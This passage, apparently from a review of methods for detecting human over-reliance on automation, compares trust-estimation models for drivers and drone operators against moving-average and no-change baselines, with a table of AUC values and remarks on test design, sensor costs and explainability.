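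*Understanding Trust Toward Human versus AI-generated Health Information* (2025) uses the stricter method, testing classifiers on one participant at a time after training them on the others, because physiological signals are known to generalise poorly from one person to another. The classifiers used gaze, heart rate, skin conductance and skin temperature. Participants were reading health information and had nothing to control, so the results apply less readily to a reliance detector than the method does.

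### Comparing a model with a moving average

A model is worth the extra effort only if it does better than a moving average on the same data. Jeevanandam and Jain compared their estimator with two other models, and Fukuchi and Yamada compared theirs with random timing, but neither comparison included a moving average.

This matters because people often continue with what they are doing. A simple no-change rule would predict that whoever is in control now will still be in control later. Suppose a driver uses the automation half the time and switches at random. The table gives the rule's AUC for three average times between switches, alongside the average AUC for the set-based estimator.

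| Seconds ahead | No-change rule, 1 minute between switches | 2 minutes | 5 minutes | Set-based estimator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.95 | 0.74 |
| 30 | 0.68 | 0.80 | 0.91 | 0.74 |
| 45 | 0.61 | 0.74 | 0.87 | 0.80 |
| 60 | 0.57 | 0.68 | 0.84 | 0.82 |

The no-change rule would predict best at 15 seconds in all three cases, and at every horizon if drivers switched only every five minutes. Real drivers don't switch at random, though, and construction zones probably prompted many of the switches in the experiment, which would help a model that takes the zones into account. A 12-second moving average would also do slightly worse than the no-change rule because it lags. Still, the models may be more useful for predicting the next minute than for describing the present.

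A fair test would run both methods on the same recordings, from people whose data had not been used to tune either method. The experimenter would set the two thresholds to give equal false-alarm rates and compare hit rates and detection delays. The drone logs would suit a first test, but the experimenter would still need a separate judgement of when reliance was miscalibrated.

The models also need data that a moving average does not. Jeevanandam and Jain could not fit their model to three of the 20 drivers, because these drivers never switched between automatic and manual control during the first part of the drive. An operator who never switches may well be the most over-reliant, and a moving average would classify that person within seconds. Their method also asks drivers about their trust, risk and workload from time to time, which is less practical in a storm than at a red light.

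Sensors add another cost, because the physiological classifiers need wristbands, electrodes or eye trackers that may slip or lose the signal.

Opacity matters most when a cue is wrong. An operator who asks why the drone detector fired can get a complete answer, such as that they had steered for seven of the last 12 seconds in clear weather. Fukuchi and Yamada acknowledge that their explanations of Pred-RC's decisions are after the fact, and they could only suspect that the blue background had caused its error. A Kalman filter falls between the two in opacity, because an engineer can trace each change in its estimate to a particular reading and gain.

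None of these models would correct a benchmark that is wrong for the individual operator. A better estimate of the operator's trust would only raise the detector's confidence when it wrongly flags a skilled pilot for flying by hand. A designer with time to build one statistical model would probably gain more by using it to estimate P_H for each operator and keeping the moving average to measure reliance.
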